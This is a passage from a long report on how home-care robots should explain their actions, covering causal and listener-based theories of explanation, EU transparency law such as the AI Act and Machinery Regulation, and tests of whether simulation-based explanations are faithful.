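People adapt their explanations to what the listener knows. In an experiment that Miller describes, Ben Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight. Participants then explained the assault to somebody who already knew either about George or about the circumstances of the fight. They tended to mention what they thought the other person didn't know.

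Model reconciliation turns this habit into a calculation. It keeps Sakai and Nagai's condition that the explanation ε, added to the user's picture of the situation Π, must lead her to expect the robot's plan π, and adds that ε should be as small as possible:

choose the smallest ε for which plan(Π + ε) = π,

where ε may contain only points on which the robot's model differs from the user's.

Jakubczak, Sridharan and Mansouri describe a similar method in *Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning and Theory of Mind for Transparency in HRI*. In their example, Mary asks a robot to bring her cookbook, which she keeps in a box in the kitchen. The robot finds a crossword puzzle in the box and eventually finds the book in the living room. When Mary asks why it went to the living room, the program compares the robot's beliefs with its model of her beliefs and looks for conflicts relevant to her question. It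 finds that she thinks the book is in the kitchen, so the robot tells her that the book was in the living room and that somebody may have moved it. The robot doesn't mention the crossword puzzle until she asks what was in the box.

Jakubczak and colleagues demonstrated the method on two simulated exchanges, without any users, and took the model of Mary's beliefs as given. What the robot explains depends on that model, so if it wrongly assumes that Mary already knows about the move, it will leave out the one fact she needs.

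### A factor that would have changed the act

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's account of actual causation starts from what happened instead of from what the listener knows. A factor caused an act if three conditions hold, which I give here in simplified form for a robot:

1. The factor was present and the robot performed the act.
2. If the factor had been different, the robot would have acted differently. In this test, we may also change some of the other circumstances, as long as those changes alone would not have altered the act.
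3. The factor contains nothing superfluous, so no part of it would pass the test alone.

The extra freedom in the second condition deals with cases where one cause hides another. Araujo, Holthaus and colleagues give an example in *Kaspar Causally Explains*, using Kaspar, a humanoid robot for autistic children. Kaspar's eyes are shut, and the picture of a lion in front of it has fallen off the table. Neither opening its eyes nor putting the picture back would on its own let Kaspar see the lion, so a simple "what if?" test finds no cause. But if we imagine that one of these changes has already been made, the other would let Kaspar see the lion, so the closed eyes and the fallen picture are both causes.

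Araujo and colleagues built this test into games in which a child shows Kaspar a picture of an animal. A human operator enters the state of the scene on a keyboard, a program works out the causes, and Kaspar says, for instance, that the child is holding the picture too high. If there are several causes, Kaspar gives only the one experts ranked highest, to avoid overwhelming the child. Twenty adults, all staff or doctoral students at two universities, watched videos of the explanations and rated them above neutral for clarity, usefulness and other qualities. The survey did not test whether the adults could predict what Kaspar would see next.

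### Where the two accounts disagree

When the woman crosses the robot's path, we can reduce the robot's decision to three lines:

- If nobody is in the way, go straight on.
- If somebody is in the way and turning is quicker than stopping, turn left.
- If somebody is in the way and stopping is quicker, stop.

A woman was in the robot's way, and turning would take three seconds, while stopping would take five. Both facts caused the robot to turn, according to Halpern and Pearl's conditions for causation. If she had not been in the way, the robot would have gone straight on, and if turning had taken eight seconds, it would have stopped.

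These causes are the same whoever asks, but the smallest difference between the models depends on the listener. Suppose that three people ask about the turn, and that each of them knows how the robot chooses except for the gaps or mistakes in the table:

| Who asks | What they expected | Smallest difference |
|---|---|---|
| The woman, who thinks that turning is slower than stopping | Stop | Turning is quicker |
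| Her son, who didn't see her get up | Go straight on | She was in the way |
| A visitor, who didn't see her get up either and wrongly thinks that the robot avoids folds in rugs | Go straight on | Either she was in the way, or the rug has a fold in it |

Model reconciliation works better for the woman. She already knows that she was in the way, so a robot that picked this cause from the list would tell her nothing new.

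The visitor's case shows the opposite problem. Suppose the robot's map contains a fold in the rug straight ahead, but the robot ignores folds when it chooses an action. An explanation that mentions the fold would make the turn seem sensible to the visitor and would be as short as the true one. But the robot would have turned with or without the fold, so Halpern and Pearl's conditions exclude that explanation. It would also confirm his mistake about rugs.

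It seems best to use the accounts together. The robot could first find the causes, then drop those that don't distinguish the act from the foil, and then drop those the listener already knows. Halpern and Pearl partly did this. Miller reports that, in their separate definition of an explanation, they start from all the situations the listener considers possible and look for facts that rule out enough of them to identify the cause.

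Neither calculation can correct a bad model of the robot. In the sunlight example, the program may identify the walking frame as the cause if the designer includes the factor "walking frame in the way". If the designer instead includes "sensor reading below 40 centimetres", the program identifies the reading, which is what the controller used.

### A candidate list

These findings suggest five things that a robot might need to disclose. A simple test for each is to ask what the woman would wrongly predict if the robot left it out:

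| What to disclose | Example | What she might wrongly predict without it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | "I am fetching your tablets before I bring the water." | The robot has forgotten the water and won't come back |
| The decisive perception | "My sensor detected something 35 centimetres ahead." | The robot will go straight on whenever the floor looks clear to her |
| The rejected alternative, with the reason | "Stopping would have taken two seconds longer." | The robot will stop the next time she walks across |
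| Uncertainty | "It may only have been bright light." | Clearing the floor will put an end to the turns |
| Limits of ability | "I can't tell whether you have fallen." | The robot will call for help if she falls |

An explanation often needs to include the robot's goal only when the goal isn't obvious. If the robot is carrying a glass of water towards the user, she hardly needs to hear that its goal is to bring her water. The goal is also less useful when an action fails. Miller reviews experiments in which people explained a successful action by its goal, but gave more weight to a missing condition when something had prevented the action. If the robot comes back without the water, "the kitchen door was shut" is more useful than a statement of what it was trying to do.

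The rejected alternative is the item people are least likely to think of, judging by Kopecka and Such's survey. But it is very informative, because the reason for rejecting it reveals a preference that will apply again. From "Stopping would have taken longer", the woman can infer that the robot will put speed before extra distance next time too.

Miller's review suggests that a robot disclosing uncertainty should also give the cause of its doubt. One of the review's main findings is that probabilities "probably don't matter" in explanations, by which Miller means that a statistic is a poor answer to a "why" question unless a cause comes with it. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most students did. Similarly, "I was 70% sure that something was there" would probably not help the woman much. "Bright light can confuse my sensors" gives her a cause for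 the doubt, and she can check whether the sun is shining on the floor.

Limits of ability differ from the other items because a question about an action may never bring them up. Nothing the robot does on an ordinary morning depends on whether it can recognise a fall, so neither formal account would include this limit in an explanation. The robot would have to mention it without being asked, preferably before the user relies on the robot to recognise a fall.

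Nobody appears to have tested this list as a whole. A test would have to give people explanations with and without each item and compare their predictions with what the robot then did.

### The cost of saying too much

A robot that disclosed all five items after every turn would be exhausting. It could also leave the woman with a worse understanding, because people assume that a speaker mentions only what is relevant. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger, whose experiments Miller describes, asked people to predict a student's grades. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied, either 3 or 31. Others also received irrelevant details about him, and their predictions were less extreme, as though the study hours mattered less. The effect disappeared when the researchers said they had picked the information at random. If the robot mentions its battery level when it explains a turn, she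 may conclude that the battery influenced the turn.

An explanation can also say too little. Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave people different explanations of automatic song recommendations. Explanations that were both correct and complete gave people the best understanding of the system, but took the most effort for what they gained. People liked correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification. The researchers advised making explanations correct and complete without overwhelming people, though Miller notes that the first two aims conflict with the third.

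Conversation eases the conflict because the robot can give one fact and wait for the next question, as Jakubczak and colleagues' robot does with the crossword puzzle. People should also need fewer explanations as they get to know a system. Miller warns that a machine that explains every decision unprompted may become more distracting over time.

Explanations can also reveal private information. "I am fetching your tablets before I bring the water" is a good explanation when the woman is alone, but a visitor who hears it learns about her medication. Short explanations raise another privacy problem, because the robot must keep a record of what each person knows in order to leave out what the listener already knows. Jakubczak and colleagues' robot keeps a separate model of each user's beliefs and a history of them. If Mary's guest asked why the cookbook took so long, the shortest explanation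 might disclose something about Mary that the guest didn't know. In company, the robot could say, "I had to fetch something else first." The visitor would understand the delay, and the woman could ask for the details later.

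## What does the law require a robot's user to be told?

No European Union law that applies in October 2026 seems to require a home-care robot to tell the woman why it turned aside. Its manufacturer must make sure she knows she is dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. From January 2027, a machinery rule will also require some robots to communicate what they are going to do and why, but it may not cover hers.

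### Who owes what to whom

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence and places duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. For a robot, this is usually the manufacturer. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that people who use an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers. So if the woman bought the robot herself, it has a provider but no deployer. If a care company lent it to her, the company is the deployer.

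The Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as deciding who gets public benefits. It can also be high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an independent assessment.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The table shows the rules since that amendment, along with two other EU laws that deal with explanations.

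| Rule | Who must inform whom | About what | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | The provider informs anyone who interacts with the system | That it is an AI system, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider of a high-risk system informs the deployer | How to interpret and use its output, and its limitations | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for products |
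| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer informs a person affected by certain decisions | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, perhaps with little effect before December 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III | The manufacturer builds the machine to inform its operator | What the machine is going to do and why, in some cases | 20 January 2027 |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for the data informs the person concerned | The logic of certain automated decisions | 25 May 2018 |

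### "You are dealing with an AI system"

Article 50 is the rule most likely to cover a home robot today. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are interacting with an AI system. People must be told this clearly, no later than the first interaction.

Under the non-binding guidelines, the systems covered include humanoid robots, robots that work alongside people and robotic companion pets. The system must be capable of a two-way exchange, which can be physical or spoken. The rule doesn't cover a robot in a closed industrial setting that isn't meant to interact with anyone.

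The exception for obvious cases depends on what a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would realise in the circumstances. The white column plainly isn't a person, but the woman might think a nurse was speaking through it, so the robot's shape alone may not make it obvious that an AI system is answering her. The European Commission also expects providers to take account of elderly people and children where a system is likely to interact with them. Small print in the manual would be a poor way to inform her.

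If the robot acts on her behalf, other people may need information too. Under the guidelines, an AI agent should disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for, so a robot that phones the pharmacy to reorder her tablets should tell the pharmacist both. Article 50(3) adds a duty for systems that recognise emotions. If a care company's robot tries to read the woman's mood from her face, the company must tell her that it is doing so. If she bought the same robot for herself, there would be no deployer to owe her that information.

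According to the guidelines, Article 50(1) is meant to help people make informed decisions, avoid over-reliance and calibrate their trust. A notice that the robot is an AI system can do only a little towards this, because it gives the woman no way to tell whether the robot's claim "I went round your walking frame" is true.

Some American states have similar rules for AI companions, meaning systems designed to sustain a human-like relationship with a user. Since November 2025, New York has required their operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. A talking companion robot could plausibly fall under either law, but neither requires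 it to explain its actions.

### Information for the care company

Article 13 requires much more information, but providers owe it to deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They have to cover, among other things:

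- how accurate the system is, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy
- circumstances that could lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- where applicable, what the system can do to provide information relevant to explaining its output
- where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret its logs.

Under the first item, if the manufacturer knew that sunlight on the floor could produce false readings, it would have to say so in the instructions. A care company could then advise the woman to close her living-room curtains. Article 13 gives her no right to hear this from the provider, although the robot might well come with a manual containing the same warning.

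For most home robots, however, Article 13 will not apply directly. The AI Act lists product laws in two sections of Annex I, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. Under the new Article 2(2), only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to high-risk AI systems related to Section B products, apart from some provisions on testing. This excludes Article 13. Lawmakers made the change because the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap, and they wanted simpler rules for machinery that uses AI.

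In return, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the relevant requirements of the AI Act, including those of Article 13, and apply by 2 August 2028. It is still undecided how much of the list above they will include.

Article 50 isn't among the remaining articles either. Read literally, the Omnibus therefore exempts a high-risk AI system in machinery from the duty to tell people that it is an AI system. That would be odd, because a harmless talking toy would have to identify itself while a robot strong enough to injure someone might not. It would be less odd if the robot contained two systems, a high-risk one that avoids collisions and an ordinary one that talks, because Article 50 would still apply to the one that talks. But a single vision-language-action model could do both jobs, and no court has yet decided how to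 treat such a model. A manufacturer would be unwise to rely on the exemption, because the guidelines list robots among the systems covered.

Under the amended Act, AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The program that stops the robot from hitting the woman is clearly a safety component. The program that composes its spoken answers looks more like user assistance, so the robot's manufacturer could argue that this program isn't high-risk. That argument would be weak if she relied on the answers for her safety, for instance if she could be hurt when the robot says "I will wait here" and then moves.

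A robot that is a medical device would stay under the AI Act, because the law on medical devices remains in Section A. If its AI is high-risk, Article 13 will apply from 2 August 2028. However, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where product laws already give equivalent protection, and it may limit AI Act duties there. In addition, a system on the market before 2 August 2028 has to comply only if its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. A company that sold the first unit in July 2028 could therefore go on selling identical robots without meeting Article 13.

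### A right to an explanation of decisions

Article 86 gives a right directly to the person affected. The European Commission's *Article 86* sets these conditions:

1. A deployer has taken a decision on the basis of the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one used in critical infrastructure.
2. The decision has legal effects for the person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.
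3. The person considers that it has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights.

They can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

The robot's turn in the living room doesn't meet the first condition, because avoiding obstacles isn't a use listed in Annex III and no deployer made a decision. Article 86 could apply if a local authority used an AI system to assess the woman's entitlement to home care, gave it the robot's records of how well she moves around, and then reduced her care. She could then ask the authority for an explanation, but Article 86 wouldn't require the robot to give one.

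*Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from the Austrian Sozialministerium that predates the Omnibus, gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which Article 86 applies. The Omnibus kept that date but postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, so the right to an explanation would not yet apply to any system. A person seeking an explanation could reply that the systems are already listed in Annex III. The text doesn't clearly settle the question.

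The European consumer organisation BEUC has higher hopes for the right. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, is more sceptical and describes the right as overshadowed by its equivalent in the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR right covers decisions that a machine takes alone, so Article 86 will mainly help when a person takes the decision after seeing the AI system's output.

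### The Machinery Regulation's "what" and "why"

The EU rule closest to the woman's question is in the ergonomics section of Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Section 1.1.6 of Annex III requires manufacturers to reduce the discomfort, fatigue and stress of the people who operate a machine. They must take into account the principle that machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy should, where relevant, respond to people appropriately, in words or through gestures and movement. These machines should also communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, such as "what it is going to do and why".

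This requirement is narrower than a general right to a robot that explains its reasoning. It covers planned actions, so it applies more clearly to "I am going to turn left because you are in my way" than to an answer to "why did you just do that?". It also covers only explanations to operators. The woman probably counts as one when she sends the robot for water, but her visitor doesn't. Because the requirement applies only "where relevant", the manufacturer also has some room to decide that an explanation isn't needed.

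A robot that goes on learning in its user's home is clearly self-evolving, while one that turns at a fixed distance of 40 centimetres is not. Lawyers could dispute whether the term covers the many robots with a neural network that learned its behaviour in the factory and no longer changes.

A home robot may also fall outside the Regulation, because the Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner probably fits that exclusion. A robot that carries things to a frail person and moves around her all day is harder to call a household appliance, but a manufacturer might argue that it is one.

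Annex III also requires the control system of a self-evolving machine to allow the recording of data on its safety-related decisions where software performs a safety function. The data must remain available for one year after collection, solely to show that the machine conforms to Annex III if a national authority makes a reasoned request. This requirement is a legal counterpart to the event logs that engineers build, but the woman has no right to read the data.

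The Omnibus did not change the ergonomics rule, the recording duty or the January 2027 date. Its changes to the Machinery Regulation concern the new requirements for high-risk AI. The European Parliament and Council added a temporary rule that systems meeting the relevant AI Act standards will count as meeting those requirements until machinery has its own standards for such AI.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

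The most detailed ruling on what an explanation must contain is about credit scoring, not robots. The EU Court of Justice decided the case, C-203/22 *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, under data-protection law on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found her not creditworthy enough. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the check, had reached that result.

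Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court held that this means a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result. A complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible enough for the person to understand the decision and contest it.

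The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. In the living-room example, the equivalent would be telling the woman that the robot would have gone straight on if she had been more than half a metre from its path. Publishing the robot's scoring formula would be like disclosing the algorithm.

Companies often object that their methods are trade secrets, but the Court did not accept this as an automatic reason to refuse disclosure. The company must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

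The right to such an explanation covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, so it would not cover the robot's turn. It might well cover a decision by a care company's software to cancel the woman's visits, based on the robot's records and with no human involved.

### Does the explanation have to be faithful, and who could check?

The Dun & Bradstreet judgment comes closest to requiring a faithful explanation when it refers to the procedure "actually applied". A credit agency that gave a customer a plausible reason it hadn't used would not be explaining that procedure. The agency can still simplify, since the Court wants the explanation to be concise, but the Court did not specify how much the agency may leave out.

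The other rules are weaker on this point. Article 50 doesn't concern the causes of behaviour. Article 13 requires the instructions in the manual to be correct, but doesn't cover each answer the robot gives. It could still help indirectly, because a manual is incorrect if it says that the robot reports the real reasons for its movements when a separate program only guesses them. Article 86 requires explanations to be clear and meaningful but doesn't mention accuracy, although an invented reason would hardly serve the purpose that BEUC describes.

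The Machinery Regulation's requirement that a robot communicate comprehensibly what it will do and why is better read as ruling out false reasons. But the Regulation sets no test for this, and a manufacturer could argue that "I am going round your walking frame" complies even if the frame is not the real reason for the robot's path. IEEE 7001 does require honest information, but it is a voluntary standard.

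A national authority would be best placed to check a robot's explanation. It could request the recorded data on safety-related decisions, which might show a reading of 35 centimetres and no identified object. Because those data are kept to show conformity with Annex III, which includes the ergonomics rule, the authority could arguably compare them with the robot's stated reasons. However, the law requires the decision to be recorded but not the spoken explanation, so the authority might have only the woman's memory of what the robot said. An independent assessor could test the robot before it goes on sale, but only where the law requires such an assessment, and the assessor would concentrate on safety functions.

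The woman could complain to an authority. She could also request a copy of her personal data under the GDPR, which might include parts of the log if the manufacturer stores it on its own servers. Those parts would be a list of times and distances, and she would need an engineer to tell her whether they matched what the robot had said.

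## When is an explanation by internal simulation faithful?

A home-care robot turns left as a woman crosses its path, and she asks why. It answers, "I would have come within 20 centimetres of you if I had gone straight." That answer is far easier for her to use than a log of times and distances, but whether it is faithful depends on how the robot got the figure.

### Three ways to get the same answer

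The user would hear the same sentence in each of three cases. The robot may have stored the prediction that its consequence engine made before the turn, or it may have re-run the simulation after she asked. The figure may also come from a separate simulator that had no part in the choice, such as one the manufacturer added to a robot whose neural network steers without it.

Only the stored prediction reports the deciding process directly, because the engine used that very figure to reject going straight on.

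The re-run that Winfield proposed is a reconstruction. It should give the same result if it starts from an exact snapshot, uses the same code and settings, and involves nothing random. But the engine that Blum and colleagues built kept adjusting how far ahead it simulated, so the snapshot has to include that time as well as everyone's position. Suppose the engine had simulated 12 seconds ahead and predicted that the woman would come too close after 11 seconds. A re-run that stopped after 10 seconds would show no problem with going straight on, so the robot would either have no explanation for its turn or give a wrong one.

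A separate simulator might predict the robot's turns very well without being part of their cause. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, illustrate the difference with a flagpole, an example several philosophers have used. We can work out the pole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height.

Arnold and colleagues argue that a social robot's explanations must accurately represent how the system operates, and that after-the-fact rationalisations are a serious problem in robots that share spaces with people. One of their reasons is that people judge failures by their causes. Dropping a cup because the gripper failed is quite different from dropping it because the robot mistakenly believed somebody had told it to.

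Because the engine is a governor, its stored predictions can explain why the robot rejected an option, but not why the controller proposed it. In the corridor experiment, the designers laid a grid of 18 points over the floor, and each candidate action was to drive to one of them. If the woman asks why the robot went left and not right, the true answer may be that turning right was not a candidate action. The robot can tell her this only if it can consult the list of candidates as well as the simulations.

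### How errors get in

The simulated world always differs somewhat from the real one. Blum and colleagues measured the difference by recording six robots driving for 489 seconds and comparing their paths with the simulator's predictions. The typical error grew steadily over longer periods, probably because the motion-capture system's coordinates were rotated by about three degrees.

If the woman's visitor steps in from outside the engine's area of attention and the home-care robot brakes hard, the simulation can't explain why the robot didn't slow down earlier, because the visitor wasn't simulated. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* similarly notes that perceptions a robot has disregarded may cause unforeseen results.

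These errors make the prediction wrong, but they don't necessarily make the explanation unfaithful. Suppose the engine predicted a distance of 20 centimetres when the real distance would have been 60. "I predicted that I would come within 20 centimetres of you" is still a faithful explanation, because that prediction caused the robot to turn.

The copied controller can also behave differently from the real one. In the corridor experiment, both ran the same code, but the copy received simulated sensor readings. When Blum and colleagues ran the whole experiment in simulation, robots got stuck on walls, or occasionally on each other, in 10 to 20% of runs. The team discarded those runs and suspects that the simulated infrared sensors responded too weakly. If a robot keeps learning and updates the copy after the turn, a re-run will show what the updated controller would do, which may differ from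 what the controller did at the time.

Gaps in the robot's memory can make it attribute an action to the wrong component. If the home-care robot has a reflex like the corridor robots' but logs only the engine's decisions, a swerve caused by the reflex leaves no entry. A program that searches the log for the cause would find the engine's latest decision and might report that instead.

Finally, a person or a program has to turn the engine's numbers into a sentence. Winfield's sample answer about not wanting to bump into the user leaves out the other options and the distance that counted as too close. It also attributes a wish to the robot, although the engine only subtracted a penalty from a score.

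Small errors matter more when an explanation covers several decisions. Suppose a re-run chooses the same action as the original 95% of the time. If the engine decides twice a second, a five-second manoeuvre contains ten decisions. If errors in different decisions are independent, the chance that the re-run matches all ten is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

So about four in ten of these accounts would contain at least one decision the robot didn't make. To get the whole sequence right 95% of the time, the re-run would have to match each decision about 99.5% of the time.

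The errors probably wouldn't be independent. If the map had the armchair in the wrong place, several decisions in a row might be wrong while manoeuvres elsewhere in the room were unaffected. If errors clustered like this, more than 60% of the accounts would be right throughout, though never more than 95%. Starting each decision from its own stored snapshot would also help, because a mistake in one decision couldn't put the simulated robot in the wrong place for the next.

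### Two robots that got in each other's way

An experiment that Winfield describes shows how a faithful explanation can rest on a false prediction. Two robots with the same consequence engine drove towards each other, each trying to reach a goal behind the other. Each engine modelled the other robot as continuing in a straight line.

In four of the five runs, the robots passed each other without difficulty, normally because one turned first. In the other run, both turned at the same moment, into each other's path. They did the brief "dance" that people do on a pavement when both step the same way, then passed safely.

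If somebody had asked one of these robots why it turned, a faithful answer would have been, "I expected you to keep going straight." The expectation was wrong, and Winfield suggests that the experiment arguably demonstrates false beliefs, but that expectation produced the turn. "You were going to drive into me" would be a worse answer, because it presents the failed prediction as a fact about the other robot.

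The robot could also go wrong by using hindsight. If it re-ran the scene with the path that the other robot actually took, it would see that turning led to trouble and find no good reason for having turned. A faithful re-run has to repeat the original prediction, including its mistakes.

Five runs are too few to show how often such dances happen, and they involved only robots, not people. But "I expected you to keep walking" would still be a useful explanation for the woman, because she would learn that the robot may do the wrong thing if she stops suddenly in front of it.

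Other experiments show why such assumptions are worth disclosing. Winfield's team built robots that stepped in when another robot, standing in for a person, was heading for danger. By default, the robots assumed the person hadn't noticed it. In some experiments, the robot first called out "danger!", and if the other replied "ok, understood", it changed its assumption and didn't intervene. If the home-care robot works this way and blocks the woman's path to a wet patch on the floor, it could truthfully explain, "The floor is wet." But "I assumed you hadn't seen that the floor is wet" would also tell her that she could have prevented the interruption by answering.

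### A robot that kept changing course

Winfield's team also gave one of these robots, a Nao, a dilemma. Two robots standing in for people headed for two danger zones at the same time, and the Nao started midway between the zones with no rule for choosing whom to rescue first. In three of the five trials, it set off towards one robot and then switched to the other. The team had seen the same behaviour in earlier trials with e-pucks.

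Winfield calls the robot "pathologically indecisive" and attributes this partly to the engine's constant re-evaluation, which may have led the robot to choose a new action about once a second.

Suppose a home robot did this with the woman and her visitor. If she asked, "Why did you come to me?", it could answer, "Because you were in danger." That would be true and would probably satisfy her. But the visitor was in danger too, and the robot had already set off to help him, so her danger explains only why the robot went to help someone. It doesn't explain why the robot abandoned him for her.

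A more faithful answer would be, "You were both in danger, and I had no rule for choosing between you. I started towards him, then re-evaluated and came to you." This is less reassuring but much more useful to anyone who has to fix the robot. A designer could add a rule for such cases, or make the robot keep to its choice for a few seconds. To give that answer, the robot would have to store every change of course with the predictions behind it, and the program that writes its explanations would have to mention the change.

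### A test by intervention

An engineer can test an explanation by changing the factor it cites, keeping everything else the same, and counting how often the robot's action changes as the explanation implies.

Researchers have used the same idea with language models. According to *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a faithful explanation should mention a factor if and only if that factor influences the decision. An engineer should therefore also change something the robot didn't mention and check that its action stays the same. The engineer should repeat the scene too, because a robot with noisy sensors won't do exactly the same thing every time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) similarly warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence when a language model's behaviour isn't deterministic.

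Suppose the engineer tests the robot's statement that it would have come within 20 centimetres of the woman. A volunteer takes her place and crosses the room 60 times, with these invented results:

| Scene | Runs | Turned left | Went straight on | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer crosses close to the robot, as the woman did | 20 | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| Volunteer crosses more than half a metre clear of the robot's path | 20 | 2 | 18 | 0 |
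| Volunteer crosses close to the robot, with the curtains closed | 20 | 19 | 0 | 1 |

The explanation implies that the robot would have gone straight on if she had been far enough away. Moving the volunteer away raised the share of runs in which it did so from 0 to 90%:

18/20 − 0/20 = 0.9.

Closing the curtains, which the robot hadn't mentioned, made no difference. This is a good result, but with only 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. The engineer should also check the log for the two runs in which the robot turned left anyway.

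By contrast, "I went round your walking frame" would fail the test if the robot still turned left in 19 of 20 runs without the frame.

The "if and only if" condition is too strict if the engineer applies it to every possible change of action. The robot would have stopped if turning had been slower, so the delay also influenced its action, but the delay doesn't help explain why the robot didn't go straight on. It seems best to count only changes between what the robot did and the alternative she had in mind.

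### What a pass does not prove

A robot that doesn't use simulation to choose its actions could pass this test. Suppose it turns left whenever its sensor detects somebody nearby, and a separate simulator supplies the 20-centimetre figure for its answers. It would turn when the volunteer crossed close by and go straight on when the volunteer stayed farther away, as the explanation implies.

The engineer could tell the two robots apart by having the volunteer approach quickly from two metres away, on course to cross right in front of the robot. A robot that predicts would turn early, while one that reacts to its sensor would keep going until the volunteer was close.

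A more direct method is to change the prediction and leave the room as it is. The engineer could replace the predicted 20 centimetres with 90 before it reaches the rest of the control system, preferably using a dummy instead of the volunteer. If the robot goes straight on, the prediction plays a part in its choices. If it turns anyway, either the prediction plays no part or something else, such as a reflex, overrides it.

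The test also can't establish why the robot turned on one particular morning, because it shows only what the robot usually does in similar scenes. A fault or a reflex might have caused that turn, and the engineer needs the stored record to find out.

A true explanation can also fail when the engineer tests it. If a toolbox had also been in the robot's way, moving the volunteer would have changed nothing, even though the robot had correctly predicted that it would come too close to her. The engineer would have to move the toolbox before testing the effect of the volunteer's position.

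When researchers can't recreate the scene, they can check whether an explanation helps predict what the system will do next. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a study of language models, a predictor guesses the model's answer to a changed question, first without the explanation and then with it. If the second guess is better, the explanation was useful. But an explanation can help us predict behaviour without citing its cause, just as the length of a flagpole's shadow helps us work out the pole's height but doesn't cause it.

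### Has anyone measured this?

No known study has intervened on a robot's decisions to test whether its simulation-based explanations are faithful. The closest is probably *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which studies self-driving cars in simulated traffic.

When a passenger asks about something the car has done or plans to do, their program, CEMA, goes back to a moment before the action, simulates 100 ways the traffic could have continued, and checks which features of those simulations correlate with the action. For example, if the car changes lane mostly when the vehicle ahead is slowing down, the slowing ranks high as a cause. In one scenario, a passenger asks why the car isn't going straight, and CEMA answers that going straight would take longer. When the passenger asks why, its answer is that the vehicle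 ahead is slowing down.

The car's planner simulates the traffic before it chooses, but CEMA explains the choice by running new simulations instead of reporting the ones that led to it. CEMA also alters the probabilities slightly, so that even behaviour by other vehicles that the planner rated almost impossible has some chance of appearing.

In four traffic scenarios, CEMA's causes agreed with expert explanations. It still found the main causes when the researchers extended one scenario to 20 vehicles and 180 candidate features, and when they made the predictions of other vehicles' behaviour less accurate. The expert explanations came from the paper that introduced the planner, so they are better evidence than a layperson's guess. CEMA also partly applies the intervention test, because other vehicles behave differently from one simulation to the next. But agreement with experts doesn't show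 that the cited cause changed the car's decision. To show that, the researchers would have had to remove the cause and let the planner choose again.

Gyevnar and colleagues also gathered evidence on plausibility by asking 200 people to rate explanations. On average, CEMA's explanations scored at least as high as the best ones written by other participants, and people trusted self-driving cars slightly more after seeing explanations.

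*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) comes closer to testing faithfulness, though its method does not use internal simulation. The method builds a causal model from the robot's behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions that determines what the robot does next. The paper reports that the method correctly identified the causes of differences in behaviour, both in randomly generated problems and in a larger simulated case. Working directly from the tree makes these causes much easier to establish than they would be in a neural network.

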